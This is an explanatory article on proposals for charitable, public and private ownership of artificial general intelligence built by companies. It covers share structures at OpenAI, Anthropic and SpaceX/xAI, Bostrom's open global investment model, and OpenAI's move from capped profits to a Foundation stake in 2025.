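# Who should own artificial general intelligence built by a company: proposals for charitable and public ownership

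## What there is to own, and who owns it now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Several companies, most of them American, are trying to build it. If one succeeds, the company will own the AGI and the shareholders will own the company, unless someone arranges otherwise beforehand.

Some proposals would put a charity in charge of the company developing artificial general intelligence, or have the company promise to give away part of any enormous profit. Others would move shares into a public fund, by agreement or by law, or would share the technology without changing who owns the shares. Opponents of all these proposals think ownership should stay where it is. A developer and its shareholders own different things, and knowing what each owns helps in comparing these positions.

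### What "the rights to AGI" consist of

A company that built AGI would hold a collection of assets, each with its own legal protection, and no court or registry would issue it a title to the AGI as a whole.

The most important asset is the model weights, a computer file of the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, so in practice owning the weights means being the only one who has them. Trade secret law supports this by letting the holder of valuable information sue someone who steals it, provided the holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law gives no remedy against a rival who arrives at the same result independently, and its protection ends once the secret is out.

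Copyright and patents probably matter less. Copyright covers the human-written code around a model, but it is unclear whether it covers the weights, because US law requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights. A patent lets an inventor bar others from using a method or device, generally until twenty years after filing, but the inventor must publish how it works. A patent is often a poor choice for a training method, because rivals could quietly copy the published method inside their own data centers.

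A developer might not own the computers it uses. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. Cloud providers also keep a fee on Claude sales made through their marketplaces, and those sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the money from AGI would therefore go to the owners of the computers and sales channels before shareholders received any.

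Equity, meaning ownership shares in the company, is a different kind of claim. The company owns the assets, including the weights. A shareholder has rights against the company but owns no part of the weights and cannot demand a copy. Microsoft has both kinds of claim on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft came away with a 27% equity stake and kept its contractual access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Fortune (2025). A company could grant the same access to someone who held no shares.

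### Money, votes and dilution

Equity combines economic rights (a share of the company's profits, and of its value if someone buys it) with control rights (the right to vote, appoint directors or veto decisions). Company law allows founders to separate the two.

Suppose a company has ten shares and pays out its entire yearly profit of $100. The founder holds four shares, a charity three and outside investors three. If all the shares are alike, the founder receives $40 and casts four of the ten votes, too few to win alone. If each of the founder's shares instead carries ten votes, the founder casts 40 of 46 votes, or 87%, and still receives $40. The charity still receives $30 but has less than 7% of the votes. Alternatively, the company could issue the charity one extra share that pays nothing but appoints the directors. Everyone's income would stay the same, but the charity would decide who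 runs the company. A plan to "give the public 30% of an AI company" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the 30% refers to profits, votes or both, and who appoints the directors.

Unequal shares are common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the US had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

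Each existing holder's percentage also falls when a company issues new shares, which is called dilution. Suppose the ten-share company is worth $1,000 and sells ten new shares at $100 each to pay for a data center. The charity's three shares are still worth $300, because the company now has $1,000 more. But the charity now holds three of twenty shares, so it will receive 15% of the profits instead of 30%. Whether it ends up poorer depends on what the company does with the new money. AI developers raise money often, so a percentage promised to the public today will shrink before AGI arrives unless a contract protects it. The contract can fix a holder's votes as a percentage or grant extra shares as the company grows. Both methods are in use at the leading developers.

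### Foundations, benefit corporations and state funds

A charitable foundation is a nonprofit body that must use its assets for a stated charitable purpose. It has no owners, so nobody can take its income as a dividend. In the US, state attorneys general have the main responsibility for enforcing that purpose.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but PBC status does not transfer any shares to the public. Anthropic is a PBC. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

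A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its public. Norway's, which invests the country's oil income, is the best known. Such a fund can save its returns, help pay for government or send money to citizens, as Alaska's does with a yearly dividend.

### Who owns the main developers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It now consists of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation that the Foundation controls. At the close of the October 2025 recapitalization, which replaced capped profits with ordinary shares, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's control comes from special shares, called Class N stock, rather than from its 26% stake. These shares let the Foundation alone appoint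 all the company's directors and replace them at any time.

Those percentages are more than a year old and have probably changed. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion after raising $122 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If all of that money bought new shares, the buyers received about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's 26% fell to about 22%. These percentages are estimates from the published totals. The Foundation has some protection from a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares. The warrant yields significant extra equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share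 Rights* (2026).

OpenAI may sell shares to the public. It confidentially filed paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offering price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its share structure thoroughly separates economic ownership from voting power. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg reports, all in non-voting shares. (These are also called Class N, though they are nearly the opposite of OpenAI's Class N stock.) Amazon also has notes that it could exchange for more shares. Exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but it can exchange them only while its stake is at or below 12%.

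Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, or some 1.7 billion together, which is fewer than the 1.94 billion Amazon owns. Their control comes from one additional share, which has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, however many shares the company issues. Another share without economic rights lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board. People who bought stock in the offering have economic rights but very little say in the company's decisions.

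Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, so the fund's stake could grow while an ordinary shareholder's would shrink. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, so Anthropic still owns the shares it has earmarked for public purposes.

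xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2, 2026. SpaceX has since listed on the Nasdaq exchange, and its structure happens to match the ten-share example closely. On October 15, 2026 its ten-vote Class B shares made up 39% of all shares and 87% of the votes, going by the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Musk personally was to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026). His economic share is far smaller. In April, before the listing, he owned approximately 42% of the equity, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026).

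Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no shares of its own. Google's parent company, Alphabet, trades on the stock market, but the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Millions of people own a little of Alphabet through pension and index funds. Alphabet is one of eight large technology companies that together account for more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 index, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

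Some AI developers belong to companies with other large businesses, which complicates any plan to share equity. A public fund that received stock in OpenAI or Anthropic would own part of an AI company and little else. With stock in Alphabet or SpaceX, it would also own part of a search engine or a rocket business, whether or not anyone thought the public had a claim on those. The developers' owners also overlap. Google competes with Anthropic while owning more than an eighth of it, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, bought Anthropic stock in a private sale alongside the listing.

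### AGI as a legal trigger

Some arrangements would take effect only once a company has built AGI. The contract then needs a test for AGI, and no agreed test exists. In the usual definition, "most work" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of what employers pay for, and "as well as people" could refer to the average worker or the best specialist. A system may also outperform experts at mathematics but do routine office jobs badly, and the definition has no rule for weighing one against the other.

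The vagueness of the term "AGI" can decide who gets a fortune when a contract depends on it. A developer that must give up profits once it reaches AGI has a strong incentive to deny having reached it, while the intended recipients have a strong incentive to announce it early. A court would have to choose between two reasonable readings.

Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's license excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, so OpenAI could cut Microsoft off by declaring that it had. Fortune reported that the October 2025 deal extended Microsoft's access through 2032 to include AGI models, with an independent panel to verify them. The panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still has to agree on a test for AGI, and someone has to choose its members.

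Drafters can also avoid the term "AGI". A promise can take effect at a given level of profit, which accountants can measure, or on a fixed date, or immediately, as when a company hands over shares today. These triggers are easier to enforce but may not coincide with the arrival of AGI. A company might earn vast profits without AGI, or build AGI and earn little because competitors drive prices down.

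### The proposals side by side

Current American proposals range from voluntary to compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policy frameworks that support sharing the gains from AI broadly, and one mechanism under discussion is a public fund that holds stakes in AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their equity to a government fund under a seven-member commission. The fund would have votes and board seats, and would make payments to the public as it grew. President Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes with the industry, but as of July 2026 nobody had published any details.

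The table sorts these and the other main options by what they would share and who would receive it.

| Arrangement | What it shares | With whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private ownership, with no special arrangement | Nothing beyond ordinary taxes | The state, as tax collector |
| Charitable control, as at OpenAI | Shares and votes | A charity whose mission is to benefit humanity |
| Windfall Clause, an advance promise to donate part of extremely large profits | Profits | Humanity, through donations |
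| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | The value of some shares, without votes | Recipients that Anthropic selects |
| Public fund set up by agreement | Shares, with or without votes | A state, or citizens through payments |
| Sanders bill | Half of the shares, with votes and board seats | A state fund that pays citizens |
| Government stakes under discussion at the White House | Shares, on unpublished terms | A state |
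| Release or transfer of model weights | Technology | Anyone with enough computers, or a chosen charity or state |

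## The case for leaving ownership with private shareholders

Building AGI is extremely expensive, and nobody knows which company will succeed, if any does. Anthropic alone has signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Defenders of private ownership argue that investors provide this money because they expect to keep the gains if the company succeeds. If a government or charity can claim part of those gains afterwards, investors will want better terms next time or take their money elsewhere.

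Suppose an investor puts $100 million into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the stake in the tenth grows to $2 billion, double the original $1 billion total. If the state then takes half the shares of the surviving company, the investor is left with $1 billion and has earned nothing for the risk. Taking half of that one stake eliminates the entire profit because the state did not share the nine losses. A 20% claim would have cut the profit from $1 billion to $600 million.

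An investor who expects a public or charitable claim on a company will demand a bigger stake for the same money, which raises the company's cost of capital. This argument applies mainly to future companies, because today's developers have already spent much of what they raised and a new law cannot undo that. But even a one-time claim on today's successful developers could discourage investment in the next risky technology, because investors will have seen it happen.

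There is little direct evidence of how large this effect would be for AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic announced the 5% pledge to its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 (Rao, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, 2026). A month later, the company and its selling shareholders still raised nearly $120 billion, even though Senator Sanders's plan had also been public for months. Investors may have thought his bill would fail, so the sale is weak evidence about how they would respond to a claim they took seriously. The sale does suggest that a modest pledge announced before investors buy does not deter them.

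### Taxing and regulating without owning

A government can collect money from an AI company and restrict what it does without owning any of it. Tad DeHaven (2026) makes this argument in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The federal government already taxes and regulates these companies, buys from them and can take them to court. If it also became a major shareholder, DeHaven argues, it would be like a referee with a financial stake in one of the teams. He also rejects Norway and Alaska as precedents, because their funds grew out of oil and minerals that the government already owned or controlled.

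A government can have a lot of control over a company without owning shares in it, as the defense industry shows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the US government typically has no direct stake in companies such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, yet controls them more closely than it does most businesses. The government is their main customer, issues their security clearances, limits what they can share with foreigners, stations its own staff in their plants and can legally require them to fill its orders first.

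A drawback of taxing profits in an industry like this one is that a company can become enormously valuable long before it makes a profit. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion today. It makes no profit for ten years while its value climbs to $1 trillion, and from year 11 it makes $50 billion a year and pays all of it out to shareholders. The government can have either a 20% tax on profits or 20% of the shares, free and without voting rights. The table leaves out other taxes and assumes the company issues no new shares.

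| What happens | 20% cash tax on profits | 20% non-voting shareholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years 1–10: no profit, rising value | Nothing | No cash, but shares that rise from $20 billion to $200 billion |
| Government wants money in year 10 | Nothing to sell | $100 billion from selling half its shares |
| From year 11: $50 billion profit a year | $10 billion a year | $10 billion a year, or $5 billion if it sold half |
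| Company collapses in year 8 instead | Nothing | Nothing, except from shares it sold earlier |

Both arrangements pay the same once the profits arrive. The advantage of shares is that the government can sell them early to someone willing to bet on future profits, and the buyer bears the loss if the profits never come.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, had a market value of $2.5 trillion shortly after its June 2026 listing, although it had lost $5 billion the year before, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Does AI Pose a Risk in Retirement Portfolios*. Because of that loss, a 20% tax on profit would have raised nothing for the year, while a 20% stake would have been worth $500 billion on paper after the listing. By November the company's value had fallen to about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so the stake would have lost $110 billion.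 A government trying to sell that many shares would also have pushed the price down.

An advantage of the tax is that new shares do not dilute it. A company that makes no profit for ten years has to raise money, usually by selling stock. If those sales reduced the government's stake from 20% to 15%, its shares would bring in $7.5 billion a year from year 11, while the tax would still bring in $10 billion. Shares do better when a company keeps its taxable profit low, for instance by booking income in a low-tax country, because the share price can still reflect income that escapes the tax.

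For investors, a 20% profits tax and a 20% non-voting shareholding are nearly the same. Each takes a fifth of all future profits, so the company is worth about a fifth less to the other shareholders. Someone who accepts the tax therefore cannot reject the shareholding just because it discourages investment. The stronger objections are to surprise and selective treatment. Investors can plan for a tax that they know about beforehand and that applies to every company, but not for a law that takes shares from a few companies after they have succeeded.

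### Open global investment

Many defenders of private ownership would simply leave things alone. Bostrom proposes a more deliberate version, which he calls open global investment. He offers it tentatively, as an option to compare with government-run and international projects. The version with a single American company works roughly as follows:

1. The company developing AGI lists its shares on a stock exchange. It can be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation.
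2. People, pension funds and governments around the world buy the shares, including those of countries that the US regards as rivals. A limit of perhaps 20% per country keeps any one of them from dominating. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity also hold a significant portion.
3. All shares earn profits, but they carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares have one vote, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone can buy Class A, while Classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders could receive some of the Class C shares.
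4. The US government regulates the company under ordinary law. It can block a product it considers unsafe, or halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards.
5. The government promises not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. To make breaking that promise costly, the company puts some of its data centers abroad. Bostrom even suggests giving several foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that enough of them acting together could shut down the data centers in the US.

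The model also works with several competing companies, and Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether one or several would be better. In the single-company version, the government might help the company stay ahead by obstructing its rivals and waiving antitrust law.

Step 3 could concentrate control despite the wide ownership in step 2. If 90% of the shares were Class A, 9% Class B and 1% Class C, Class C holders would cast about 85% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. So far the companies have kept votes concentrated. Zinner reports that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside its listing, all of it non-voting. Members of the public got votes with their shares, but the founders can outvote them.

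Other parts of the model are closer to reality than when Bostrom wrote in mid-2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. Anyone with access to US markets can now buy Anthropic or SpaceX shares. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund plans to keep its Anthropic stake, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and the Danish pension fund PKA made a large gain on an early investment, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026). In *AI #132 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi granted that some shares were already widely held, but saw no sign of the stronger corporate governance or the government framework for responsible AI that the model also requires.

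#### Why Bostrom prefers it to a national project

Bostrom mainly compares open investment with a "Manhattan Project for AGI", in which the US government would build AGI itself. He thinks open investment is easier to achieve because the people who would have to agree to it lose less. Company leaders and investors keep their positions and shares, and taxpayers do not have to fund it. The necessary company and property law already exists, whereas an international project would need a treaty, which could take years.

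Bostrom also hopes that wide ownership would protect an AGI company from government seizure, because wealthy and influential shareholders in many countries would lose money if it were seized. Multinationals building in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason. Bostrom also hopes that rival states would feel less need to race if they could own part of the leading company, although he concedes that this would not be enough at present to make them give up their own programs.

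Bostrom's fairness argument is that Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population, and a US national project would leave everyone else without ownership or influence. He compares national ownership with ownership through the stock market using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the worldwide Gini would be about 0.96. He puts the figure for global stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so ownership through the stock market would be slightly less unequal.

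Both figures are close to the maximum, and the second is a rough estimate from data on overall wealth. The result depends on measuring inequality across the whole world. Among Americans, equal public ownership would have a Gini of 0, while the richest 1% hold 54% of publicly traded stock, by Bostrom's figures. Most Americans would therefore own more of AGI under a national project, and foreigners with savings would own less. Bostrom's calculation also assumes full nationalization. A public fund that took a fifth of the shares and left the rest on the market would exclude far fewer foreigners.

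### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection is that people with no money to invest would get no shares. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that the realistic alternatives, a national project or a privately held company, would probably give them even less. Governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services. He also considers a future so rich that one owner could give everyone more than they could use by donating 0.1% of a fortune, though he lists several reasons not to count on it. All these answers depend on someone else acting for people without capital, and nothing in the model requires anyone to do so.

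The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the model would give the largest gains to founders and early investors. He thinks they have increased the risk of a catastrophe that could end humanity, and that the model would reward them for it. According to the summary in *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), Bostrom replied that society does not normally tax people for adding to such risks, and that it might be wrong to punish them retroactively for following the incentives that existed. Bostrom thinks moral blame is more appropriate, but he would accept higher taxes on very large gains if the rates stay well below 100%.

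Other critics argued that company law is the wrong tool for a technology that could kill everyone. Directors answer mainly to shareholders, who profit from moving fast, while the whole world bears the danger. Bostrom's partial answer is that a dangerous project would need the consent of both the company and the host government, whereas a national project would need only the government's. But the company's veto adds safety only if the company would refuse something that the government allows, and the profit motive makes that less likely. Bostrom also acknowledges that when there are several companies, one that holds back may just lose the business to a competitor.

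He intends the model only for the period before AI far surpasses people. Critics replied that by then the owners might be powerful enough to block the arrangement meant to replace it.

The model also depends on the US keeping its promise not to seize the company. According to Algon, Bostrom replied to critics who doubt it would that investors still buy American financial assets in large quantities. Those purchases show confidence that the US will pay its debts, which is a much easier promise to keep than leaving alone a company that may hold the most valuable technology in the world. By DeHaven's count, the Trump administration had taken or announced stakes in more than 20 private companies by June 2026.

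### What the public already owns through pensions

Many people who have never bought a share already own a little of the AI industry through their pensions. In *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, Anthony Randazzo examined filings from the largest US public pension funds for the first quarter of 2026 and found that the top 25 had 8.6% of their assets in about 50 AI-related companies. He estimates that all US public pension funds together have $500 billion to $600 billion or more in such companies, or roughly $1,500 to $1,800 per US resident. The estimate excludes private investments, and only part of the money is in companies trying to build AGI.

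Little of this was a deliberate investment in AI. Los Angeles County's $94 billion fund discovered in 2026 that between 8% and 19% of its money depended on AI, mostly because AI companies had come to dominate the stock market. Private retirement accounts become dependent on AI in the same way through index funds, which buy every company on a list. Some public funds invested directly. North Carolina's pension fund put $40 million into OpenAI and committed $250 million to Anthropic, and by June 2026 its Anthropic stake was worth over $600 million, according to Traders Union's *North Carolina pension fund favors AI investments over SpaceX IPO*.

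Foreign savers also have stakes in AI developers. At least 182 pension funds in various countries have invested in a group of developers that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*. These stakes can be a tiny share of a fund's assets, however. Norway's sovereign wealth fund manages about $2.34 trillion and held about $1.2 billion of SpaceX, or about 0.05% of its assets, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *A US$60 million stake in SpaceX balloons to US$2 billion*.

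Pensions spread ownership less evenly than these totals suggest. Most American public pension plans promise a retired teacher or police officer a fixed income, so a rise in AI stocks does not increase the pension. It mainly reduces what the state or city has to pay into the fund, and a crash increases that amount. People with no pension or savings own nothing this way, and they may include many of the workers who lose most if AGI replaces their jobs. Savers also rarely vote the shares themselves. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

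## The case for a charitable owner, and what OpenAI's charity gave up in 2025

Shareholders want a company to make money for them, and a government answers to its own citizens. Some people therefore want a charity to own, or at least control, the company that builds AGI. OpenAI is the main test of this idea. It began as a charity in 2015, took in investors in 2019 on terms that limited their profits, and removed that limit in 2025.

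### Why a charity

OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading company trying to build AGI. In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit" and whose staff would earn startup-like pay if it worked. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the email to argue that OpenAI should stay under charitable control. Its signatories included legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees.

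Charitable ownership appeals partly because a charity's purpose is hard to change, whereas a government's aims can change at the next election and shareholders can sell to anyone. OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and rule out private gain as a goal. The letter cites a Delaware ruling that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. A decision that clearly threatens the purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake approve it.

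A charity also has no owners to enrich, so it can make choices that would cost investors a lot of money. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Investors who bought shares because OpenAI might win would lose a great deal if it kept that promise. Altman gave a related reason in 2021, saying OpenAI had been nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit" in a company with very powerful AI.

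The charity's duty also extends beyond one country. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". But the officials who supervise the charity are local. Voters in one small state elect Delaware's attorney general. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes the charity's assets in California as benefiting the people of California and commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there. People elsewhere, such as a farmer in Kenya, are equally beneficiaries but cannot vote for either official.

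The wording of OpenAI's articles is also broad enough to fit opposing views of what its mission requires. OpenAI argued in 2025 that it could not make AGI benefit everyone if richer competitors overtook it, so raising money served the mission. The letter's signatories replied by citing a 2019 remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the true mission is for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to build it. They added that if an American company had to beat China to AGI, OpenAI could lend its staff and computers to another American developer. If OpenAI's directors choose the wrong view, the people the mission is meant to benefit cannot vote them out.

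### The 2019 profit cap

A charity cannot sell shares, which is a serious handicap in an industry that needs so much money. OpenAI had hoped for $1 billion in donations but had raised about $130 million by 2019, according to Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, in Rob Wiblin's interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. Costs were rising much faster than donations. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, said in STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that OpenAI would ideally have remained purely a nonprofit until its mission was complete, but data centers cost too much.

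OpenAI's solution in 2019 was a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples as it made progress. Sutskever said the company would become a nonprofit again once it had paid investors and employees what it owed them. Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

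Other rules protected the mission from investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their own returns. OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

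A simplified example shows what the cap was worth to the charity. Suppose a single investor puts in $1 billion with a 100-fold cap, only the investor and the charity have a claim, and the company pays out $1 trillion. The investor receives the first $100 billion and the charity receives the other $900 billion. If the charity had instead held 26% of the company in ordinary shares, it would have received $260 billion and the investor $740 billion.

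| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Nonprofit's money from 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

Both arrangements pay the charity about $35 billion when the total payout is about $135 billion. Below that total, the shares pay more because they earn 26 cents of every dollar from the first one. Above it, the capped structure pays more because every dollar beyond the first $100 billion goes to the charity. A charity that swaps a capped structure for shares therefore gets more if the company does moderately well and much less if it does extremely well.

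#### What the example leaves out

OpenAI had many investors with individually negotiated caps, and employees held capped stakes too. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), but later had a reported claim on roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Every extra capped claim meant the company had to earn more before the charity received its surplus. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that the caps totaled about $272 billion. With that total, the charity's break-even point between the caps and 26% of the shares rises from $135 billion to about $368 billion.

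In addition to its right to the surplus, the charity held a capped stake of its own, so it would have received something before the caps were reached. It got the stake in 2019 in exchange for the assets it transferred to the subsidiary.

The caps may have been rising as well. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports that the cap would increase by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If those increases compounded, the $100 billion cap in the example would reach about $619 billion in ten years, and the nonprofit's share of a $1 trillion payout would fall from $900 billion to $381 billion. After fifteen years the cap would exceed $1.5 trillion, and the nonprofit would get nothing from that payout. If the reports were right, the charity's claim on the profits was already set to shrink before anyone proposed removing the cap.

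### From the plan to end nonprofit control to the final deal

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to remove the company from the control of the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9. OpenAI published its plan on December 27. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

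Investors had pushed OpenAI to simplify its capital structure. In its latest funding rounds, some had insisted on a right to withhold promised money, or to get their money back with interest, if the company did not do so. About $26.6 billion depended on the change, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who owned a competitor, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025. OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. In April, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. They wanted the assets properly valued and distributed to charities independent of OpenAI.

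The *Not For Private Gain* letter followed the same month. Its signatories objected that the new company's directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests, and that only shareholders could sue over how the directors balanced those interests against the mission. They also argued that no price could make up for losing control, since even a wealthy charity could not buy as much influence over AGI as OpenAI's nonprofit already had. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate.

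Chan Loui agreed that control was hard to price, because the charity could guide the work only from inside the company. But she could also see why the board might sell it. The charity had about $19 million in assets and a part-time volunteer board, while the company was valued at about $157 billion and had investors who wanted the charity out of the way. The board had also tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023. If the charity no longer had control in practice, it might do better to take as much money as it could get.

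OpenAI reversed course on May 5, 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation under it. Jennings said she and Bonta had prompted the change. OpenAI still planned to remove the caps. Altman said they had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

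The reversal supported one of the letter's complaints, that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure required ending nonprofit control. Investors accepted nonprofit control once the caps were gone. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. Investors may have objected only to the caps, or they may have expected the charity to use its control sparingly.

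In September, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion (*Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, 2025). California signed its agreement on October 27. The next day Delaware said it had no objection, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, agreed to it in return for its own stake and new partnership terms.

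### The terms

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its rights under the capped structure for 26% of the new company. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises tenfold. OpenAI said the number of shares will be larger the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, but it did not publish the formula.

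The Foundation's Class N stock does more than let it choose the company's directors. While it holds that stock, the company needs its written approval to:

- change the company's mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, other shares that vote in board elections
- change the company's charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder

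Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. It must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. The agreement gives him time to go to court but no express veto.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On everything else, they have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. How much the safety rule limits directors depends on which decisions count as safety decisions, and the California agreement does not define the boundary. For example, releasing a model early to beat a competitor is a commercial decision that can also affect safety.

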